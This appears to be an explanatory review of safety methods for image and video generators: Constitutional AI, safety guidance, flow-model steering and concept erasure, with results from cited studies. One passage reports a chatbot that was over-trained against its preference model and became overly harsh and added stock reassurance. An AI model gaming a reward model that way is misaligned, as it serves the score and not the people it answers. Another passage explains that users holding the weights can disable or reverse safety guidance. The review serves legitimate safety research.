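# Principle-guided alignment for image and video generators that cannot easily judge their own output

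## What is principle-guided alignment, and why are pictures a hard case?

Principle-guided alignment is a family of methods that use written principles to train AI models to behave acceptably. People write the principles, and an AI model applies them to many thousands of outputs, work that paid human raters did in earlier methods. Researchers call the list of principles a constitution. The approach began with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and produce text.

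A text-to-image generator turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Because a diffusion model outputs only pixels, it can't review its work and describe what is wrong, as a chatbot can with its own text. How much this matters depends on what principle-guided training involves, which is easiest to see in the text version.

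### Constitutional AI

The best-known version comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) aimed to train a chatbot to handle harmful requests well without any human labels marking answers as harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost any request, and then trained it further in two stages.

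In the supervised stage, the model answers a prompt designed to bait it into bad behaviour. A fixed instruction then asks it to criticise its answer by a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen, and another asks it to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. This loop is called critique-and-revise. In one example, a user wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app called VeryEasyHack. Its criticism is that breaking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. Its rewrite advises against doing so and mentions the legal trouble. The researchers then pair the original request with the rewritten answer, leaving out the steps in between, and fine-tune a language model on such pairs, which means they continue its training until it gives the better answer straight away. They used 182,831 prompts, most of them machine-written,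 with four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each.

The other stage uses reinforcement learning, in which a model adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The fine-tuned chatbot writes two answers to the same harmful prompt. A separate language model, the feedback model, receives the prompt, both answers and a principle as a multiple-choice question. One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The feedback model's probabilities for options A and B become one training example. The team trained a preference model, which scores answers, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons that concerned only helpfulness. They then trained the chatbot to write answers that score well.

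Crowdworkers who compared the resulting chatbots judged the one with only supervised training less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than one trained in the standard way on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. After reinforcement learning, the chatbot was less harmful than either, with little loss of helpfulness, and it almost never gave a bare refusal. So a good part of the gain came from the stage in which a separate model does the judging. That is encouraging for pictures, because this stage doesn't require a generator to comment on its own work.

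Bai and colleagues also tested whether writing a criticism first improves the rewrite. It did for small models. For large ones, asking for a rewrite directly worked about as well, and the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated even when the rewrite that followed was an improvement. A language model has the answer it is rewriting in its input whether or not it writes a criticism first, so a large model can skip the criticism but still needs access to the answer.

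Too much reinforcement learning made the chatbot overly harsh, or led it to add stock reassurance, telling people they were "valid, valued, and cared for". It had learned to produce what the preference model scored highly, which only roughly matched what the researchers wanted.

Anthropic still trains models in broadly this way. In January 2026 it replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, because it believes a model given the reasons will better handle situations the rules don't cover. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses.

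### The method in four steps

Stripped down, Constitutional AI needs four things to work:

1. Read the output. Some model has to take in the finished answer.
2. Judge it by a principle, and preferably say what is wrong.
3. Revise it, changing the offending part and keeping the rest.
4. Learn from the result, so that the next answer is better from the start.

One model can easily handle every step in text, because the request, answer, principle, criticism and rewrite are all strings of words. Even so, the rewrites never perfectly preserved the rest of the answer. When Bai and colleagues scored successive rewrites, harmlessness rose with each round and helpfulness, scored separately, fell.

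With pictures, each step can fail on its own. A generator might be unable to interpret its own output even when another model can. And even if a critic (a model that identifies whether and how an image breaks a rule) judges correctly, there may be no way to fix the picture without redrawing it.

### What the principles have to cover

The harms from images differ somewhat from those of text. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), published when ChatGPT gained a new image generator, gives a reasonable list that includes sexual images of real people who never consented, images of child sexual abuse, photorealistic gore, material that encourages self-harm, and hateful or extremist propaganda. It also covers instructions for weapons and other crimes, which a generator that can render text can draw as labelled diagrams. Deception belongs on the list too, because some outputs pass for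 photographs and the same system can alter a real photograph in ways that harm the person in it.

Few of these rules depend only on whether an object is present. OpenAI generally allows violence in fiction and art, and it allows hateful symbols in critical or educational settings. It also concedes that some bullying images would look harmful only to the person they target. Applying such rules requires a judge that can consider the whole picture and, where possible, its purpose. This is the argument for using written principles instead of a list of forbidden words, and it also makes the reading step hard to omit.

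### How a diffusion model draws

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, a program takes a real picture and adds random noise in many small steps until nothing recognisable remains. In the standard formulation, which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, set out in their survey, each step amounts to

x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · noise

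Here x_{t−1} is the picture before the step, x_t is the picture after it, and β_t is a small number that sets how much noise the step adds. The network receives a noisy picture and the step number, and it estimates the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate, called the noise prediction, and the noise the program added.

To draw something new, the system starts with pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a little of the prediction, and repeats. It works in small steps because removing all the noise at once would be far too hard. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) puts the usual number of steps at around fifty.

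Doing this on every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the work to a smaller space. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder shrinks a picture to a compact grid of numbers and a decoder restores it. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. These grids make up the latent space. The generator adds and removes noise there, and the decoder turns the finished grid into pixels in a single pass at the end. Stable Diffusion, the openly released generator that Schramowski and colleagues studied, works this way.

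A network called a text encoder turns the words of the prompt into lists of numbers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the original Stable Diffusion uses the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that learned to match images with their captions, and version 3 combines two encoders of that type with a language model called T5. The denoising network uses the encoded words through cross-attention. At several layers, it computes a weight for every encoded word at each location in the half-made picture and feeds the weighted mixture into that location, so different regions can respond to different words.

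On its own, this tends to follow the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, found a way to strengthen the effect. During training they deleted the prompt from a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a prompt and without. At each drawing step the system then makes both predictions and combines them:

guided prediction = unconditional prediction + s × (prompt prediction − unconditional prediction)

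The number s is the guidance scale. At s = 0 the prompt has no influence, and at s = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prompt prediction. Above 1, the system deliberately exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. For example, if the unconditional prediction for one number in the grid is 0.2 and the prompt prediction is 0.3, then s = 7 gives a guided prediction of 0.2 + 7 × 0.1 = 0.9. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.) Higher values give better individual images but less variety among them. Since the formula only adds and subtracts predictions, it can also push away from a description, which is the idea behind safety guidance.

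### Where the diffusion model gets stuck

Such a model fails at the reading step. Its denoising network takes in the half-finished picture at each step of generation, but it returns only another grid of numbers in the shape of the picture. It has no output for reporting that the flag in the background carries a swastika, and no way to take a principle as an instruction. The text encoder does handle language, but it processes only the prompt, not the picture.

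Checking the prompt is not enough to prevent harmful images, because prompts that seem harmless can also produce them. Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion and generated ten images from each. A standard toxicity detector flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, but automatic classifiers judged 39% of the images inappropriate. The share ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images.

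The 39% figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers found the prompts by searching for images related to hate, violence, nudity and similar themes. The researchers also report that the classifiers over-flag at a rate of around 9%, which would still leave roughly three images in ten correctly flagged. Even that lower number is too far above 1.5% for a word filter to make up the difference.

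A smaller experiment in the same work shows that a model can produce harmful images even when nothing in the prompt hints at harm. The team used a template to write a prompt for each of fifty countries, such as "japanese body", and generated a hundred images per country. For Japan, more than 75% of the images showed explicit nudity, against an average of 35%. The researchers trace the difference to the training data, web images in which the words "Japanese" and "Asian" often accompany sexual material. The violating images, meaning those that break the policy in force, come from an association inside the model rather than from anything objectionable in the prompt.

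Cleaning the training data reduces unsafe outputs but does not eliminate them. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on image collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% when the collection had no unsafe pictures to 26.4% when 9.6% of its pictures were unsafe. This difference appeared only under adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke bad output. When the researchers removed every training image that any of four automatic judges had flagged, 13.6% of outputs were still unsafe. Some of these may be false alarms, but the share is too large to justify leaving finished pictures unchecked.

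Another objection is that a diffusion model can already judge pictures to some extent. If its noise predictions were exact, the difference between the prediction with a description and the one without would show how to change a noisy picture to fit the description better. In principle, one could use that difference to estimate how well a given picture fits "graphic violence". Ho and Salimans discuss this implied classifier but are wary of it, because a trained network's predictions are only estimates and generally don't correspond to any real classifier. Even a good one would only measure how well a picture fits a description someone had supplied. That is useful for steering generation, but it is far from enough for a critique, because the classifier couldn't distinguish a war photograph from propaganda or identify which part of the image should change.

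A generator of this kind needs something else to judge its pictures. The natural candidate is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can receive the finished image and a written principle, just as the feedback model in Constitutional AI received two answers and a principle. Using its verdict to train the generator is harder than it is for text, because the reward arrives only when the image is complete and it is unclear which of the many denoising steps went wrong, as Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*.

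### Models that can take pictures in

Diffusion is no longer the only way to make a good picture. According to OpenAI's addendum, the company's earlier DALL·E series is a diffusion model, while 4o image generation is an autoregressive model embedded in ChatGPT. An autoregressive model builds a sequence one piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the earlier ones, as language models do. To make pictures this way, a system first needs a tokeniser that turns an image into a sequence of codes, much as a sentence is a sequence of words. Pictures and sentences can then share one sequence, and a model with the right training can take in a picture and continue in words.

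OpenAI lists the ability to take images as input first among the differences from DALL·E, and mentions it as a source of risk because users can upload a photograph of someone and ask for changes. The same ability could also help with critique-and-revise, because a unified multimodal model, which can both understand and generate images, could in theory check its own output against a principle and try again.

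*Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) sorts unified models by how closely their parts connect. Some, such as Chameleon and Janus, predict text and image codes with a single network. Others, such as BAGEL, run text and images through one network but produce the image by diffusion. Qwen-Image uses a looser design, in which a vision-language model processes the request and passes its internal representations to a diffusion model that draws the image. This complicates the claim that a diffusion model's text encoder receives only the prompt, because this encoder can also take in images, though it still runs before the new picture exists.

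The place of 4o image generation in this scheme is partly guesswork. The newsletter Interconnects AI relayed a guess that the model produces a first version piece by piece and a diffusion model then finishes it. The newsletter also made the more practical point that failures are easier to trace when a single model is in charge. In the older arrangement, one model rewrote the user's prompt and another drew the picture, so when the picture contained an elephant the user had asked to leave out, it was hard to tell which model had caused the mistake.

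Being able to read an image is different from checking one's own work, though. In the system OpenAI described in March 2025, separate classifiers and a separate monitor inspected the finished pictures. The monitor was a reasoning model custom-trained on the content policies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses reasoning and web search to make a picture, and version 2.5 followed in September 2026. But reasoning about what to draw is different from criticising the result, and research on unified models gives some reason for caution. *What Generation Knows* (2026) reports that combining understanding and generation in one architecture has not yet made them work together effectively. Part of the difficulty may lie in how the models handle images. Understanding depends mostly on what a picture means, while generation depends mostly on fine visual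 detail, so many unified models use one encoder for looking at pictures and a different one for making them.

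## Can a diffusion model be steered away from unsafe content while it draws?

In 2022 Schramowski and colleagues introduced Safe Latent Diffusion, which uses the arithmetic of classifier-free guidance to steer images away from unsafe content while the model draws them. It needs no extra training or outside classifier. On prompts likely to produce unsafe images, it cut the share that automatic judges flagged from 39% to between 9% and 29%, depending on the setting. This approach is now called safety guidance, and many later methods try to fix its weaknesses.

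### How the push works

To the two noise predictions of ordinary guidance, Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a written list of unsafe concepts, and uses it to subtract a safety term:

guided prediction = unconditional + s × (prompt − unconditional − safety term)

safety term = weight × (unsafe concept − unconditional)

Each prediction is a grid of numbers, and every position in the grid gets its own weight:

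weight = min(1, S × |prompt − unsafe concept|) where prompt − unsafe concept < λ, and 0 elsewhere

Here s is the usual guidance scale, S is a separate safety scale, and λ is the threshold that decides where the push applies.

Suppose at one position the unconditional prediction is 0.10, the prompt prediction is 0.30 and the unsafe-concept prediction is 0.40, with s = 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.20 = 1.60. With safety guidance on, the prompt prediction minus the concept prediction is −0.10, which is below the threshold. Multiplying its size by S = 1,000 gives 100, which the cap reduces to a weight of 1. The safety term is then 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, which reverses the direction of guidance and gives a prediction of 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.20 − 0.30) = −0.65.

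The paper misprints the cap as max(1, …) instead of min(1, …). The printed formula would make the weight 100 in this example and the guided prediction about −223. According to the accompanying text, the factor is clipped to avoid damaging the image, and MindSpore Lab's *stable diffusion safe*, a port of the released code, limits it to 1.

With S at 1,000, any gap above 0.001 gets the full weight, so in practice the weight is close to an on/off switch. The threshold is also crude, because it tests the signed difference between the two predictions rather than how close they are. If every sign in the example is flipped, the prompt leans towards the unsafe concept just as much, but the difference becomes +0.10. That is above a threshold of 0.01, so the weight is 0 and no push is applied. A much higher threshold catches this case, but then the push applies almost everywhere in the picture.

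Two more controls govern timing. During a warm-up of several steps, the system leaves the picture alone so that its overall composition can form. Momentum then strengthens corrections that keep pointing the same way:

safety term = weight × (unsafe concept − unconditional) + m × momentum

new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × safety term

Momentum builds up during the warm-up, before the system applies the safety term, so an image that starts out heading toward unsafe content gets a stronger correction once the warm-up ends.

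### Results on the I2P test set

Schramowski and colleagues proposed four settings, from weak to max, and tested them on the 4,703 user prompts mentioned earlier, a test set called I2P ("inappropriate image prompts"). To build it, they searched Lexica, an online gallery of Stable Diffusion pictures, for 26 keywords and phrases, such as "bullying" and "drug use", and collected the prompts behind the 250 best-matching images for each. The prompts fall into seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity.

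| Setting | Warm-up steps | Safety scale S | Threshold λ | Momentum m, β | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 0, – | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.3, 0.4 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 0.5, 0.7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.7 | 9% |

An image counted as unsafe if either of two classifiers, Q16 or NudeNet, flagged it. Q16 was trained on pictures that people in the US had rated from immoral to praiseworthy. NudeNet detects nudity, but the researchers counted only exposed genitals. Because both classifiers raise false alarms, the researchers believe that most of the images still flagged at the max setting are harmless.

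Some prompts produce far more flagged images than the average, even with guidance. Among 25 prompts from the set, the worst can be expected to give 96% flagged images without guidance and 72% at the strong setting. Guidance worked best on sexual content, where the flagged share fell from 35% to 6% at the max setting, compared with a fall from 43% to 14% for violence.

The strong setting also reduced the bias in the "japanese body" experiment. The share of images with explicit nudity fell from over 75% to 12% for Japan, and from 35% to about 9% on average across the fifty countries. But the model still tended to produce more nude images for the countries where it had produced more before, so the setting weakened the association but did not remove it.

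Guidance seems to degrade ordinary images only modestly. Annotators judged the guided image at least as good as the unguided one in about 63% of comparisons, and at least as faithful to the prompt in about 60%. Schramowski and colleagues read this as a slight preference for guidance. However, these figures count ties in favour of guidance, and annotators preferred the unguided image in about 37% of comparisons on quality and 40% on faithfulness.

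### Is it better than a negative prompt?

Stable Diffusion users already had a simpler tool. A negative prompt describes what should stay out of the picture, and its prediction takes the place of the unconditional one:

guided prediction = negative + s × (prompt − negative)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.40 + 7.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) = −0.35. Using the same list of unsafe concepts as a negative prompt reduced the flagged share on I2P to 18%, about the same as the medium setting. Safe Latent Diffusion is clearly safer than the negative prompt only at its strong and max settings.

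Safe Latent Diffusion's main advantage over a negative prompt is selectivity. A negative prompt acts on the whole picture from the first step, so it can change the result a lot. Using it for safety also stops people from using it for ordinary purposes, such as keeping text out of a landscape. At its maximum setting, which has no warm-up and a threshold that applies the safety guidance almost everywhere, Safe Latent Diffusion loses most of this advantage and often behaves like a negative prompt.

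### A very short constitution

The list of unsafe concepts has twenty entries, including "hate", "blood", "drug use", "weapons" and "cruelty". It is modelled on the content policies of deployed generators such as DALL·E. It works as a very short constitution, because it is in plain language and people can change the system's behaviour by editing it.

The list is limited as a constitution. It has no exceptions, so "weapons" covers a sword in a museum as well as one used to threaten someone. Adding "except in museums" probably wouldn't help, because the phrase may well shift the noise prediction towards museums without exempting them. Some entries, such as "harm" and "suffering", have no typical appearance for the model to avoid.

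More importantly, the method compares noise predictions with each other and never checks whether the resulting image complies. In terms of the four steps of critique-and-revise, it changes the image without reading it and doesn't train the model to do better next time. For sensitive uses, such as products for children, Schramowski and colleagues recommend adding a filter on finished images.

The method also relies on the generator knowing what unsafe content looks like, so the paper introducing it advises against removing all such material from the training data. This conflicts with the case for cleaning that data, though the paper's results suggest the conflict may be mild. Stable Diffusion 2.0 was trained on data with sexual content filtered out, and maximum guidance still cut the share of its images that were flagged from 40% to 10%. This isn't a clean test, because the model's text encoder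 was trained on unfiltered data.

Putting every harm in one list causes another problem. *When Safety Collides* (2026) reports that the direction away from sexual content differs from the direction away from hate, and that combining them weakens the protection. Its supplement shows the directions diverging at every step examined. The paper proposes comparing each category's direction with the prompt's direction at every step, then pushing away only from the category that matches best. This should work well when an image has one main problem, and less well when it is both sexual and violent.

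*Detect-and-Guide* (2025) addresses the missing check more directly by using the diffusion model's internal knowledge to detect unsafe content before steering, partly because indiscriminate steering disrupts prompts that combine several concepts. This is a limited form of self-diagnosis in which the model doesn't write a critique.

### Keeping the scene and adjusting to the viewer

Another way to limit the damage is to give the generator something safe to draw instead. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) assign an unsafe prompt to one of the I2P categories and pair it with a safe phrase, such as "full clothing" for sexual content. Two copies of the drawing process start from identical noise, one following the prompt and the other the safe phrase. The system blends their latents only while the blend still closely resembles the starting noise. This is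 roughly the first 20% of steps, according to the paper's supplement, when the overall scene takes shape. The aim is to keep the setting and composition the user asked for.

The method depends on identifying the right category, which the detectors did for at most 78% of prompts. Vice and colleagues tested the steering itself using the correct labels from the datasets, so their safety results don't account for detection errors.

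What counts as unsafe also depends on the viewer. Schramowski and colleagues offered four settings because an adult artist and a four-year-old need different ones. The weak setting may leave nudity in an oil painting, while the medium setting tends to add a bikini and the strong setting something closer to a dress. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) replace these fixed settings with user profiles. They simulated 1,000 users with different ages, religions and health conditions, and had a language model infer what each would want to avoid. They then trained a small add-on network that takes a profile as input and adjusts the drawing, leaving the original weights frozen. Unlike safety guidance, this method requires training.

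On the I2P prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced flagged images 38% of the time, and Safe Latent Diffusion at its strong setting reduced this to 18%. With Lei and colleagues' add-on, which adapts to a user's profile, the rate was 17.5% for the most permissive of five profiles and 12% for the strictest, so most of the reduction applies to everyone. On a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, an AI judge rated 68% of the add-on's images as respecting the user's boundaries, against 57% for the best alternative, which rewrote prompts to suit each user. These users were simulated, and real people may be less consistent. Lei and colleagues want a fixed minimum standard that no profile can relax, covering material such as child sexual abuse imagery, and they prefer explicit user choices to guesses based on demographics.

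### Newer generators leave less room to steer

Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two current families of open generators, use flow matching. The network predicts a velocity, the direction in which the partly formed picture should change. The paths from noise to picture are straight enough to follow in fewer steps.

A safety term could still be added to a model that predicts velocity instead of noise, as long as the model makes separate predictions with and without the prompt. Ziv and Sharif (2026) explain in *Haste Makes Waste?* that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large does this. FLUX Dev's developers instead trained it to imitate guided output in a single pass, which leaves no plain unconditional prediction to subtract from. Few-step models, which finish a picture in one to four steps, also often have the guidance built into their weights. Ziv and Sharif found that these models are often less safe than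 the slower models they were trained to imitate, and that using fewer steps consistently raised the unsafe-output rate. They relied mainly on a more explicit set of prompts because they considered I2P too mild, which is a reason to treat the older I2P figures as optimistic.

Negative prompts also fail on few-step models. *VSF* (2025) reports that forcing classifier-free guidance onto these models makes the images unusable. Safe Latent Diffusion has a timing problem, since the ten-step warm-up in its medium setting would last longer than the whole generation process.

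Some researchers have moved the subtraction of unwanted content into the attention layers, where the words of the prompt influence the picture. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) removes only the part of the unwanted signal that is unrelated to the prompt, to preserve the features the user asked for.

Others bring in an outside classifier. Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing*, estimate at each step what the finished picture will look like and pass the estimate to a detector, for example one for nudity. If g is the detector's probability that the picture is unsafe, the correction to the velocity is

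correction = t / (1 − t) × (gradient of g) / (1 − g)

The gradient shows which changes to the picture would alter g the most. Time t runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (the finished picture), so the push is strongest early on. It is also stronger when the detector is confident. A limit on t keeps the first correction finite.

Choi and Yoon compared VESFlow, their method, with earlier methods on adversarial prompts. Safety-Guided Flow pushes generation away from unsafe regions, and Differential Vector Erasure steers it towards a chosen harmless concept. The table gives unsafe-output rates.

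| Generator | Method | Nudity, 79 prompts | Nudity, 400 prompts | Violence, 250 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-lite, 8 steps | None | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% |
| | Safety-Guided Flow | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% |
| | Differential Vector Erasure | 29.1% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| | VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% |
| MeanFlow, 4 steps | None | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| | Safety-Guided Flow | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% |
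| | Differential Vector Erasure | 57.0% | 33.1% | 68.8% |
| | VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% |

VESFlow works well on nudity, but about half of the violent prompts still produce violent images on the four-step model. Differential Vector Erasure has a much lower rate for violence on FLUX-lite, but Choi and Yoon note that its correction was too strong there and distorted the content. The first step matters a great deal. When Choi and Yoon skipped VESFlow's correction at that step on FLUX-lite, the share of prompts in the smaller nudity set that still produced nudity rose from 26.6% to 58.2%. A warm-up that delays the correction protects the composition, but it can miss the best time to intervene.

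Running the detector more than doubles the drawing time, from 0.95 to 2.16 seconds. To avoid this, VESFlow first compares the prompt with a list of unsafe words and skips the correction if they are far enough apart. This saves time on harmless requests but, like other prompt checks, can miss unsafe pictures that come from harmless-looking prompts. Each detector also covers only one concept, and Choi and Yoon don't claim that the method works for hate symbols or self-harm.

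*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method on Stable Diffusion 3. A trained policy adjusts the velocity, and detectors score an estimate of the final image. Both methods restore part of the reading step, since a separate model examines something close to the picture. But that model returns only a score, with no reason and no reference to a written principle.

### Anyone with the weights can switch it off

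Steering happens outside the weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. According to the documentation for Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a widely used implementation, setting the safety scale below 1 turns the guidance off. Users can also rewrite the list of unsafe concepts. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the guidance would make the model generate mostly inappropriate images. Hugging Face has since deprecated the implementation and no longer tests it.

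A company that runs a generator on its own servers controls these settings, but developers who release weights need protection that comes with the model. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes using adversarial training and classifier-based filtering for the open version of its image editor to prevent child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual images. Concept erasure goes further by training the steering away from unsafe content into the weights, so there is no setting to switch off.

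## Can a harmful concept be removed from a model's weights?

Concept erasure changes a generator's weights so that it stops drawing a chosen thing, such as nudity, a celebrity's face or a living artist's style. On tests of sexual content, the best recent methods reduce an older generator's unsafe-output rate to about 1%, though this doesn't prove that the concept is gone from the weights. Even when erasure appears to work, it damages harmless pictures more than the usual scores indicate. It also requires a concept that someone can name, and many safety principles don't correspond to one.

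### Training the model to avoid a concept

In 2023 Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, which turns the arithmetic of safety guidance into a training target. They make two copies of Stable Diffusion, freeze one and train the other. Each training step works as follows:

1. The copy in training partly draws an image from the concept's name, such as "nudity".
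2. The frozen copy makes two noise predictions for that half-drawn image, one with the name as the prompt and one with no prompt.
3. A program combines the two predictions into a target and adjusts the trained copy so that its own prediction for the name moves closer to it.

The target is

target = unconditional − η × (concept prediction − unconditional)

where η sets the strength. If the unconditional prediction at one position is 0.10 and the concept prediction is 0.40, the target is −0.20 for η = 1 and −0.80 for η = 3. After 1,000 steps, a prompt for nudity steers the model away from nudity. The method needs no example pictures because the frozen copy already knows what the concept looks like.

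The formula comes from a goal about probabilities. The edited model should draw an image x with probability proportional to

P(x) / P(c | x)^η

where P(x) is the original model's probability of drawing x, and P(c | x) is the probability that the concept c describes x. Images that fit the concept well become much rarer, while the rest should hardly change.

The result also depends on which weights change. Training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt guides the image, mostly affects prompts that name the concept, so it suits removing an artist's style. Training the other layers affects images however the prompt is worded. This suits removing nudity, which many prompts produce without mentioning it. On the 4,703 I2P prompts, training the other layers cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which its developers retrained on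 filtered data using 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417 such images.

Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. When the erasure strength η was raised from 1 to 10, the method removed 92% of nudity instead of 83%, but it reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 34% instead of 7%. Some concepts also partly survive erasure. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, the classifier's recognition rate for the erased object fell from 78% to 13% on average, but only to 54% for churches, where the model had mostly learned to leave off the crosses.

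### Rewriting the weights with a formula

Training isn't always necessary. A team with some of the same members, Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculated the new weights directly. In cross-attention, one matrix turns each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) into a key, which helps decide where in the picture the word acts. Another turns it into a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Unified Concept Editing replaces each matrix W_old with the matrix W that minimises

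Σ over erased concepts ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ over preserved concepts ‖W c − W_old c‖²

Here c is a concept's embedding and c* is the embedding of a harmless replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. The first sum makes the erased word behave like its replacement, and the second keeps other words as they were. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution:

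W = (Σ_erased W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_preserved W_old c cᵀ) × (Σ_erased c cᵀ + Σ_preserved c cᵀ)⁻¹

The calculation takes less than a minute. When erasing one concept conflicts with preserving another, the result is a compromise. For example, suppose both concepts have the one-number embedding 1, and the edit should send the first to 0 and keep the second at 1. The best W is 0.5, which only half erases the first concept and weakens the second by half.

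In the same test with ten objects, the classifier recognised the erased object in only 2.6% of images, and the edit did not harm the other objects on average. The edit was less effective on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, against 64% for Erased Stable Diffusion in the same comparison. The earlier paper reported 83% for that method, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. Gandikota and colleagues could erase 100 artists' styles with little effect on other pictures, but the model's general image quality collapsed when they erased 500.

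### Erasing many concepts at once

A company might have a long list of people and characters to remove. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *MACE* to remove up to 100 concepts. They found that the text encoder mixes information between words, so a word's meaning leaks into the rest of the prompt. Stable Diffusion can still draw a puppy after the embedding for "puppy" is replaced with the embedding for the end-of-prompt marker. MACE therefore starts with a least-squares edit that removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words.

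It then trains a separate adapter for each concept. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts a weight matrix. Each adapter learns from eight generated pictures in which another model has outlined the object, and it weakens the link between the concept's name and the outlined area. Training concentrates on the later steps of image generation, when a vague face turns into a particular person, so the method can erase Bill Clinton without affecting other people named Bill. A final least-squares calculation merges the adapters.

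Erasing dozens of celebrities one by one can still weaken a model's ability to draw people at all. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, address this by having a language model group related concepts under a parent, such as macaws and bald eagles under "bird". Each group shares one adapter, which changes a layer's output from W h to

W h + A B h

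where h is a word's embedding. The researchers choose B so that B h is close to zero for descriptions of the parent, then freeze it and train only A. Whatever A learns, the word "bird" passes through almost unchanged.

In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method had to erase 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together while preserving 100 other celebrities and 100 other objects. Each percentage is the share of images in which a classifier recognised the subject.

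| Method | Erased celebrities | Erased objects | Nudity detections on I2P | Kept celebrities | Kept objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 0% | 1.3% | 59 | 0.5% | 7.6% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 9.9% | 7.8% | 163 | 73.6% | 47.9% |
| MACE | 6.3% | 9.2% | 158 | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| Concept hierarchy | 7.5% | 4.2% | 121 | 83.4% | 65.0% |

Erased Stable Diffusion, which was designed to erase single concepts, also erased nearly everything it was supposed to keep. The hierarchical method best balances erasing and keeping concepts, although its figure for kept objects is 61.5% in another table in the same paper. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well when the erased concepts have little in common. That could be a problem for safety, because gore, hate symbols and self-harm have no obvious parent concept.

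### Changing only the text encoder

The drawing network can also stay as it is. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain only the text encoder, so that unsafe prompts reach the drawing network in a scrambled form. They minimise

L_safe − 0.2 × L_unsafe

L_safe is the average distance between the old and new embeddings of safe prompts. L_unsafe is the average of −|cosine similarity| between the old and new embeddings of unsafe prompts. L_unsafe is highest when the old and new embeddings are at right angles, so training turns the new embeddings of unsafe prompts towards directions unrelated to the old ones, and nobody has to choose a replacement concept.

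The researchers used 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts from Civitai, a prompt-sharing site. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText removed about 99% of exposed body parts across four sets of unsafe prompts, compared with 80–87% for Erased Stable Diffusion and 89–91% for MACE. It removed at least 98% under three kinds of adversarial attack, and at least 90% in every test on five other generators.

SafeText also changed harmless images less than Erased Stable Diffusion did. Hu and colleagues generated an image from each safe prompt before and after training, using the same starting noise, and compared the two with LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. SafeText scored about 0.21 and Erased Stable Diffusion about 0.5. But LPIPS doesn't measure whether the new image still matches the prompt.

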